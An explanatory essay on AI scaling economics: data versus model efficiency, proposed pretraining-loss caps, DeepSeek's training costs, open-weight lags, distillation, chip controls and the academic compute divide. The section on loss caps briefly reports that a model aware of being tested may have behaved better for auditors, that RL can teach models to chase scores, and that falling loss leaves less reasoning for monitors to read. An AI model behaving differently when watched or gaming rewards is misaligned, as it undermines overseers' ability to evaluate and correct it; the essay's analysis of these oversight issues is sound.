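The slow years were equally hard to predict from the scaling law. A forecaster in 2023 who expected OpenAI to pretrain a much larger flagship every year or two would have predicted a steady decline in loss. OpenAI trained one such model, withdrew it, and put its effort into RL. The forecaster would have been wrong about the company's plans, even if the fitted curve was accurate.

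### Where the efficiency came from

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effect of better data from that of better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published training recipe and a public text dataset that represented the state of the art, then trained small models on combinations of the two. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection that a trained classifier filtered for useful pages.

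Models trained on different text have different advantages on any test text, so the researchers couldn't compare them by loss. They used average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead, which made the results noisier. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the data improvements were equivalent to 12.0 times as much compute, and the model improvements to 3.7 times as much. If the two factors multiply, the combined gain is about 44-fold over six years, or a doubling every 13 months. The two kinds of improvement hardly depended on each other. Adding separate contributions from the model recipe and the training data accounted for 88% of the variation in scores.

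Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. Their largest training run used only a ten-millionth of 10²⁶ FLOP. At the sizes companies train, gradients can explode, memory can run out and training can become impossibly slow. Much research on network design has gone into removing these obstacles, and it may save little compute in a small model but make a large one possible. Careful filtering may also help small models more, since they have little room for useless text. A developer who filters too strictly for a very large model has to repeat the remaining text dozens of times, which can be worse than using more text of lower quality.

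*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) gives more direct evidence that the size of an improvement depends on scale. An earlier estimate had put the gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach's team removed well-known improvements from small models one by one and found that they accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other published improvements they surveyed added less than another factor of ten. They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at several scales and found that the Transformer had a better scaling exponent, so its advantage grew with compute. Extrapolating this to large training runs, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to the Transformer. Patel and Han's comparison leaves out that switch because it starts with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer.

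*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the effect with made-up numbers. A mixture-of-experts design might save only 10% of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP but be four times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP.

The new design's exponent would need to be only about 11% larger than the old design's to produce that growth. A laboratory that can afford only small experiments might reasonably discard such a design.

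The same effect complicates claims about how fast methods improve. In Davidson's example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 method would have needed 10²⁶ to match the newer model, so the natural estimate of the efficiency gain is 3.3 times. But if the company trained a model with the new method on the 2025 budget, it might find that the old method could match it with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a gain of 2.5 times. The second figure matters more for estimating how far AI could improve itself without more chips. Davidson guesses that the difference is usually small, because companies measure their progress every few months, and asks them to publish the data needed to check.

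### Loss as a basis for limits

Some American laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute to define frontier models. If leading models now fall below that threshold, the laws may not cover them. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. Pachocki proposed using loss and other measurements to set "common limits". Developers would agree not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. One milestone might be developing a successor to today's monitors, which look for misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning.

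Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI's unreleased model had reached 0.732. At the rate METR measured for 2026, the next models would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four months. At the older rate, they would reach 0.70 in about a year and a half and 0.68 in nearly two and a half years. The case for acting quickly depends heavily on whether the faster 2026 rate is real and will continue.

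Loss is useful for this purpose because it summarises a wide range of abilities in one number, doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as benchmarks do, and is available before a company starts RL. It can also provide warning of a new ability that no one has yet written a test for. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR called loss a natural metric to track. Another METR employee preferred it to compute alone because so much recent progress has come from efficiency.

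The warning would be vague, however. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki acknowledged this problem and others. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the difficulties he named: comparing companies, connecting the loss to practical safety tests, accounting for progress outside pretraining, and not knowing the floor. Without knowing the floor, nobody can tell whether a fall from 0.73 to 0.70 removes a small part of the remaining error or most of it.

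Kaplan considers pretraining loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit, which 机器之心 describes in detail. One is that loss doesn't reflect what reinforcement learning adds. For example, a limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

Companies could also make their losses look worse at almost no cost and without harming the finished product. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format. Customers pay for useful answers and never see the loss. But to lower a capability score, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, which an auditor could more easily detect. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that assigns the letter Z a probability of zero. Its loss on any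 text containing a Z is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

Kaplan's other concern is that a cap would push companies toward smaller base models and much heavier RL, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards, and a mistake in one of them can teach the model to chase scores instead of doing what people want. Kaplan argues that larger base models are easier to align, and as evidence he published automated audits of four models that had gone through the same later training. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. In order of increasing base-model strength, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67.

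This is weak evidence for a general claim. All four models come from one company, and the best-scoring model, Fable 5.2, was also the most aware that it might be undergoing a test, so it may have behaved better for the auditors. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary for this reason. He also concedes to Pachocki that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for monitors to read. Kaplan replies that the monitors will improve along with the models, but nothing guarantees that they will improve as fast.

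Progress at equal loss limits what a cap could achieve, but doesn't make it useless. If Ivanov's estimate for open-weight models applied to the leading companies, a cap would roughly halve the speed of progress, which he thinks would be better than doing nothing. Lorica points out that companies could also weaken the cap's effect by spending the waiting time finding better ways to train, then moving quickly once the limit rose.

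Larsen and colleagues, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, think a simple cap is good but worse than other ways of slowing development. They agree that companies could game it, but think it is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it involves a definite number. Comparisons between companies also matter less if each company only has to stay above a limit on its own scale, with its own test text and vocabulary fixed in advance. Don't Worry About the Vase similarly argues that, in publishing losses, the trend within each company's models matters most at first.

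Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores after RL, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI research AI systems do themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could test models before release, measure pretraining losses themselves, and check whether a company had changed its training or its test text to stay within a limit. Kaplan also supports a waiting period of some days before a company uses a new model to develop more capable ones.

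## DeepSeek and the cost of catching up

Methods that let the leading companies train stronger models with less compute may also let poorer companies compete. The best-known test case is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, and reported a training cost of $5.576 million. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, gives V3 a composite benchmark score of 94.1, against 95.5 for GPT-4o. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1.

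### How V3 saved compute and memory

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion, about one eighteenth, are active for any one token. According to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a router picks 8 of 256 small networks, called experts, to process each token, while other, shared experts process every token.

A mixture-of-experts design saves nothing if the router keeps choosing the same few experts, because the others then learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training loss, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds an adjustable number to each expert's score when the router chooses. After every training step, it lowers the number for experts that received too many tokens and raises it for those that received too few.

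DeepSeek also reduced the memory that attention uses. While a model writes, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and in a long conversation they can fill much of a GPU's memory. V3 has 128 attention heads in each layer, and in an ordinary Transformer each head would keep its own keys and values. For each token, V3 instead stores in each layer a small key that encodes the token's position and one short list of numbers from which it can rebuild the keys and values for every head. The reduced storage mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run.

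Finally, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic for training V3 with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which take up twice the memory and are slower to multiply. An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, so rounding errors are a risk. To limit them, DeepSeek's engineers rescaled small blocks of numbers separately and kept the most sensitive steps at higher precision. According to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), this was the first demonstration that 8-bit training works on such a large model.

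With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, the usual estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A network that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would have needed 18 times as much compute, though it would probably also have performed better. Meta's Llama 3 405B, released five months earlier, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly 12 times V3's compute, and scores lower on the ECI.

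The memory requirement did not shrink in the same way, because all 671 billion of V3's parameters have to be in memory. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, nearly twice as much as GPT-3's parameters at two bytes each. Anyone may download V3, but few people own a machine with enough memory to run it.

### What the $5.576 million paid for

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 GPUs. Nvidia made the H800, a version of its H100 with slower links between chips, to comply with American export rules. DeepSeek's engineers worked around the slow links by having the chips exchange data while they computed. The training cost is the total GPU hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

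| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek's reported GPU time is believable. Dividing the compute by the pretraining hours gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, a reasonable speed for this hardware. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3's design and predicts 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to DeepSeek's figure. It concludes that the design does not depart from earlier scaling laws. At the same speed and rental price, Llama 3 405B would have cost about $62 million.

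The $5.576 million covers only the final training of one model. DeepSeek says the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs on network designs, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and any failed attempts before the final run, which went smoothly and never had to be restarted from a saved copy. The 5,000 GPU hours of later training probably don't include the time spent on the R1-type model whose reasoning V3 learned to imitate.

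The rent for the final run is also a poor guide to how much money a developer needs up front. If an H800 costs about $30,000, buying 2,048 of them takes some $60 million before networking and power. Renting the same chips for a year, to allow time for research, would cost $36 million at DeepSeek's assumed price. DeepSeek has not published its total spending. In January 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent about $1.6 billion on servers, which they also used for trading and serving customers. A realistic cost of developing V3 lies between the rent for the final run and that total, and I would guess tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. That is much less than the largest American companies spend, but far more than a start-up with $6 million could afford.

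R1 has the same size and design as V3, and the reinforcement learning added to it probably cost only about $1 million. Epoch AI scores the January version of R1 at 139 on the ECI, above the 135 of the o1 preview that OpenAI had released four months earlier and a little below the 142 of the full o1. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings on the subject, describes R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. OpenAI's secrecy about its training method protected its lead for only a few months.

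### The access effect and the performance effect

A year before V3, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explained why cheaper training does not necessarily help poorer developers catch up. It defines compute efficiency as the performance a developer gets for a given amount spent on training. Efficiency improves when chips get cheaper or methods need less computation. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

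Such an improvement lets more developers afford a given level of performance (the access effect) and gives every developer better performance for the same money (the performance effect). If efficiency rises tenfold, a developer with $5 million can train a model that used to cost $50 million, while one with $500 million can train a model that would have cost $5 billion. The smaller developer can do things it could not do before, but it still has only a hundredth of its rival's effective compute.

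This simple version assumes that developers keep their budgets constant, share all improvements in method, and use only models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues then drop these assumptions. Leading companies raise their budgets much faster than others do. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Leading companies also keep many of their improvements secret. Larger budgets and secrecy widen their lead, but releasing model parameters narrows it, because other developers can then start from a model they could not have paid to train.

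Estimates published by Epoch AI in May 2026 show both effects at work.

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147 |
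| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

DeepSeek's V3 beat GPT-4 with less than a sixth of its compute, 21 months later. The updated R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an eighth of the compute, three months later. In both cases, stronger models had been released by then. Compute explains only part of the ranking, since Grok 4 scored below GPT-5 even though xAI seems to have used several times as much compute.

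### Will small models catch up?

The efficiency argument implies that the richest developers will keep their lead unless performance has a ceiling or extra compute brings ever smaller gains. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that the gains do shrink and that models trained on small budgets will eventually perform nearly as well as the best.

They start from a scaling law with a floor:

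L = 1.7 + 1070 · C^(−0.155).

A small developer spends $1,000 on training every year, which initially buys about 10²⁰ FLOP. The leader also starts at $1,000 but multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. Each year, cheaper chips give both developers 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better methods make that compute 2.8 times as effective. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. The table shows the results.

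| Years | Leader's annual spending | Small developer's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The gap peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the leader keeps increasing its spending. By then the leader has little reducible loss left, while the small developer is still improving. With the exponent of 0.057 from OpenAI's older work, the peak comes after about ten years.

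Under the same equations, the small developer falls further behind if the gap is measured in time. After five years, its model is as good as the one the leader had 2.4 years earlier. After ten years it is 4.8 years behind, although the difference in loss has halved. Whether the small developer is catching up therefore depends on whether the last small reductions in loss are worth anything.

A year later, the same three researchers and two colleagues returned to this question in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). The paper proves that the gap must eventually vanish on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model gets right. On a measure without a limit, the gap vanishes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, where C is compute. That function grows extremely slowly, but if the small developer's compute grows as aᵗ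 and the leader's as bᵗ, the difference between their values of log log C still settles at log(log b / log a) and never reaches zero.

Closely related measures can fall on opposite sides of this line. If a model must get every step of a many-step task right and its mistakes are independent, its 50% time horizon, counted in steps, is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step.

| Error per step, small developer and leader | Success on ten-step tasks | Length of task each completes half the time |
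|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.1% | 90% and 99% | 69 and 690 steps |
| 0.1% and 0.001% | 99% and 99.99% | 690 and 69,000 steps |

The gap on short tasks falls from 9 percentage points in the first row to 1 in the second, while the leader's advantage in task length grows from tenfold to a hundredfold. A programmer who checks the output every few steps would soon stop caring which model to use, but one who wants to hand over a month's work would still pay for the leader's. Chess is like the short tasks, since a cheap phone can now beat the world champion and a stronger engine makes no difference to a human opponent.

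I find this correction persuasive. The original argument works for tasks that require only adequate performance, which include many useful and many dangerous ones. It does not work for open-ended research or direct competition, where a slight advantage can decide the whole outcome. Gundlach and colleagues themselves say they are uncertain about models that learn from reinforcement learning or synthetic data, because these models no longer just approximate a fixed body of human text.

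Their evidence from real models is mixed too. The best model priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens has come much closer to the best model at any price on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. But when they compared models by number of parameters, the gap stayed constant or grew. The prices are also for using models, not training them, so a model that is cheap to use may have been very expensive to train.

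### How far behind open-weight models are

The lag between closed models and the best open-weight ones is easier to measure. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and finds the latest date on which the frontier was not clearly better on the ECI. The lag is the time since that date. It averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025, with a difference in scores of about 7 points. Between January and May 2026, it averaged four months and the difference averaged 8 points, similar to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The lag was six months under a stricter rule that requires the open model's score to be higher than the older frontier score.

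Other measures give longer lags. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. It also found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1. Developers of open-weight models may tune them more heavily to public tests, which would make the ECI lag too short. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October 2026, found that the best open model for cybersecurity was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI. Closed companies also hold back some of their strongest models, which public comparisons cannot include.

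Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months on METR's time horizons, which means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open model can. If the lag and the growth rate stay constant, that ratio will too, but the difference in hours will keep growing.

In June 2026 the company Doubleword extended a line through open-weight models' lags behind proprietary models on one index and projected full parity on 3 December 2026. In *Prediction* (2026), Doubleword treated this date partly as a joke and noted that the lag had stayed near five months across 18 benchmarks. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on 3 December and found Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

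A roughly steady lag of a few months doesn't confirm the convergence argument, because the developers keeping it steady don't have fixed budgets. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot achieved these results by building a much larger model, as the leaders had done. The outlook is better for people who only want to use a model. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from no more than a year earlier.

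### Distillation

One way to catch up cheaply is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers, and fine-tunes its own model to reproduce them. If the answers include written reasoning, the developer's model can learn ways of checking and correcting its work that the stronger model acquired through expensive reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did this openly with its own models when it trained V3 on reasoning from the R1 series.

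Using a competitor's model is more contentious. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale to build Kimi K3, and of switching between access methods to avoid detection. He also alleged that the company had used banned Nvidia chips in Thailand. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Kratsios published no evidence that would let outsiders judge how much of K3's ability came from Fable.

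Better evidence comes from what happened when distillation became harder. OpenAI and Anthropic have strengthened their safeguards against it, and Z.AI has missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes a single unnamed person familiar with the matter, who attributes the delay partly to these safeguards. If that person is right, distillation had been saving Z.AI a good deal of work.

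Distillation makes it hard to infer from figures like DeepSeek's how much it costs to enter the field. The training compute of a distilled model excludes everything the teacher model's developer spent, even though the follower's low cost depends partly on that spending. Distillation also limits how close a follower can get, because outsiders cannot copy a model before its developer gives them access to it.

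### Chip controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chinese companies have responded by using weaker chips more efficiently, as DeepSeek did, and by renting computing power abroad to get around the restrictions. On 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule began requiring licences to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres.

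Moonshot is especially exposed because it prefers overseas providers for training. The Business Times' sources say it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to them entirely. Its next model, Kimi K4, may not arrive until mid-2027 (Faisal, 2026, *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*). The rule could also delay GLM-5.5 to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

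A longer interval between releases would increase the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose a company's models are three months behind on the day of release. The company will be six months behind on average if it releases a model every six months, and nine months behind if it releases one every twelve. Staggered releases from competing developers would reduce this effect, but the rule applies to all Chinese developers at once.

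Efficiency may make up for part of the loss. In late November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. By the company's own assessment, a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. Fogelson and colleagues expect chip controls to only delay a restricted country where an ability has a natural ceiling, because its developers will still benefit from better methods and some better hardware. Where more of an ability is always better, the controls can preserve a gap indefinitely.

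The controls affect more than Chinese companies. Moonshot, Z.AI and DeepSeek supply many of the strongest models that anyone can download, so if their releases slow down, universities and small firms in other countries will have to work with older ones.

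## Universities and the price of frontier training

Universities did not always depend on models that companies chose to release. In 2012, researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet on two consumer graphics cards. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models that Epoch AI recorded for 2025 on their own, and universities produced one.

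### Who publishes and who trains

The term "compute divide" comes from *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020), which studied how unequal access to computing power affects who does AI research. Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences and asked which institutions gained after AlexNet's unexpected success in 2012. They estimated how many papers each group would have published at AI conferences if deep learning had not taken off, using conferences in other areas, such as software engineering, to account for the general growth of computer science.

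| Group | Papers per year at each AI conference, compared with the estimate |
|---|---|
| Large technology firms | 44 more |
| Universities ranked 1–50 in the world | 40 more |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | 14 fewer |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | 5 fewer |

The firms' gain is large relative to their average of only 23 papers a year per conference. They published more on their own and also worked with universities, mainly elite ones. In the life sciences and economics, by contrast, lower-ranked universities had been catching up.

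This is good evidence that deep learning favoured rich institutions, but weaker evidence that computing power was the reason, because deep learning also made large private datasets more valuable and companies were hiring professors away from universities. Ahmed and Wahed tried to isolate the role of computing by analysing the words in the papers. They found that large firms concentrated more on deep learning than universities did, which supports the computing explanation only indirectly.

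In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) examined 2,333 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference, one of the field's largest, to compare research groups' hardware. Groups with company authors reported using hardware five times as powerful as that of other groups, and about 30% of the groups with company authors had better hardware than the best-equipped academic group.

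They also studied 650 notable models and identified those in the top quarter of their period by training compute. Academic laboratories produced about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams of only company researchers produced 81%. The largest model that an academic team had trained on unlabelled data was ProtT5-XXL, a protein model. Its developers trained it on supercomputers at Oak Ridge, a US government laboratory, but still used less than 1% of the compute used for the largest industrial model.

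Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, counted 25 state-of-the-art models from industry teams in 2022 and 2 from academic teams. Their list required at least 1,000 citations and use in large projects, which probably favours companies with products. Epoch AI's list for 2025 is also hand-picked, as Stanford HAI warns. The studies define a leading model differently, so their percentages don't form a single trend, but universities have a very small share of the leading models in all of them.

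### What a frontier model costs

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of training 41 models that were among the ten most compute-intensive when they came out. A company can reuse its chips after a training run, so the paper counted only the electricity and the value the chips lost during the run. By this measure, the cost of a frontier run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 2.9. GPT-4 was the most expensive at $40 million, followed by Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million.

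These figures are much too low for a newcomer. Buying the hardware that trained GPT-4 would have cost about $800 million. A newcomer can rent instead, but a training run at public cloud prices costs, on average, about twice what it costs a company that owns its chips.

For four models, Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of the whole development, including experiments and salaries. Computing hardware accounted for 47–64%, research staff for 29–49% and energy for only 2–6%. The staff share is the least certain because it depends on guesses about what fraction of their time each model's credited contributors spent on it. Developing a frontier model cost over $100 million. By comparison, Carnegie Mellon University's robotics laboratory, the largest in the world, had a budget of $90 million in 2019.

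Cottier and colleagues extended the trend and expected a training run to cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. The cost seems to have risen more slowly. Poleg's *Old/New*, a dashboard based on Epoch AI's estimates, shows the most expensive run in July 2026 costing about $400 million, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. At 2.4-fold growth a year, it would have cost about 18 times as much as GPT-4's. The slower growth fits Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. However, the leading developers publish so little that the dashboard could be missing more expensive runs.

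The final training run is also a small part of what a company spends on computing for research and development. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared what three companies spent on the final runs for their released models with their total R&D compute spending.

| Company | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
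|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | about 10% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | about 23% |
| Z.AI, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | about 12% |

The companies spent the rest on experiments, synthetic data and models they never released. The margins of error are wide, but all three companies seem to have spent several times as much finding a good training recipe as using it. A company that learns the recipe from others should be able to skip some of that search. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this idea but Z.AI's is not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

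### The companies that remain

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing shows the sums that leading AI developers now handle. The company took in almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had committed to $895.4 billion in future purchases and leases (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026). That total excludes another $150–175 billion in estimated payments for computing. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic would need about 13 years of revenue to cover the $895.4 billion, so the plan depends on much more growth. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that revenue growth had already slowed and that the company had returned to an operating loss.

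Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in that quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Much of that computing serves customers, so the total isn't the price of a model. But the customers' payments, and the investors they attract, help to fund the research, and universities have no comparable source of income.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) names the five developers that probably have the most computing power. The table gives tentative estimates for the end of 2025 in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

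| Developer | Estimated H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1 million to 2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more |
| Meta's AI laboratory | uncertain, less than OpenAI |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 |

These five can clearly afford to train frontier models, but having the chips doesn't guarantee a good model. Anthropic had much less computing power than OpenAI in 2025 and has since released some of the strongest models. Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek stay a few months behind with much smaller incomes. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

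### Chips, power, data and engineers

A new developer with enough money would still have trouble finding chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the leading AI chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026 and would still fall short of demand. By May, GPU rental prices had risen about 30% since the start of the year. Anthropic was so short of computing power that it rented a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents from xAI, a direct competitor, in a deal worth up to $15 billion a year.

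The chips also need a building and a power supply. A data centre that draws one gigawatt costs about $38 billion to build and equip. All the world's AI data centres together can draw about 30 gigawatts, roughly New York State's peak demand. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, that would be about 25% of Japan's generating capacity, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's. Most countries could host a few very large data centres, but not an industry on the American scale.

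Data is a barrier too. Anyone can collect public web pages, but the leading companies also have private datasets, records of how people use their products, and thousands of simulated tasks for reinforcement learning. Cottier and colleagues left the cost of data out of their figures, so the true price of a frontier model is higher than they estimated.

Finally, a frontier developer needs engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B documents this work. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that it takes dedicated staff, whereas doctoral students usually work alone or in small groups. OpenAI credited 284 people for GPT-4, and Cottier and colleagues assumed that a researcher at such a company earned about $330,000 a year. Companies hired 180 professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, and by around 2020 about 70% of new AI PhDs were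 going straight into industry. That may be changing, since *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), an online summary of Stanford's index, reports that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose 22% between 2022 and 2024, and that the new graduates took jobs in academia instead of industry.

### What is lost

The most serious loss is independent scrutiny. To find out why a model behaves as it does, a researcher would ideally train it again with one thing changed. Nobody outside a few companies can do that with a frontier model, and the companies increasingly withhold information that researchers might use instead. In 2025, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40, according to Fudan University. Outsiders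 can't tell why OpenAI's pretraining loss fell so quickly in 2026, for example, because OpenAI hasn't published how much compute it used for training.

Research may also become less varied. Besiroglu and colleagues found that as papers on a topic mentioned computing more often, a smaller share of them came from purely academic teams. The academics who stay tend to study whatever models the companies release. Google published BERT, an early Transformer, in 2018, and by 2021 about 3% of all NeurIPS papers studied it or built experiments on it. BERT was cheap to use and saved many people a lot of work, but it also made Google's design the starting point for other people's questions. If Hooker is right that ideas win partly because they suit the available hardware, a mistaken choice is harder to correct when fewer groups can test the alternatives at scale.

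The companies that pay for training also decide what to build, and they have little commercial reason to develop models for neglected tropical diseases or for languages with few paying users. Outside open projects such as BLOOM, the public usually learns of these choices afterwards, if at all. Cottier and colleagues mention that concentration could have a benefit, because a few developers could agree on safety measures more easily than many. Companies held talks in 2026 about limiting the pace of development, so this possibility is not only theoretical. But the public then has to trust the same few companies that the limits are strict enough.

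### What universities still contribute

Academic research has remained relevant even though universities no longer train the largest models. Liang and colleagues studied hundreds of thousands of papers from AI conferences between 1995 and 2020, and found that purely academic teams wrote most of them. They measured novelty by whether a paper cited unusual combinations of earlier work. By that measure, the median academic paper of 2020 was 2.8 times as novel as the median industry paper. Industry papers got more attention, and those published in 2015 were 74% more likely than academic ones to be among the most cited five years later. Mixed teams had the most highly cited papers of all, but their work was less novel than that of academic teams.

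Unusual citations are a rough guide to original ideas, since a paper can combine distant fields and achieve nothing. The data also stop in 2020, before the race to build models larger than GPT-3. They show that academics and companies were doing different work at that time, which is some reason to keep both kinds of research, but not whether they still are.

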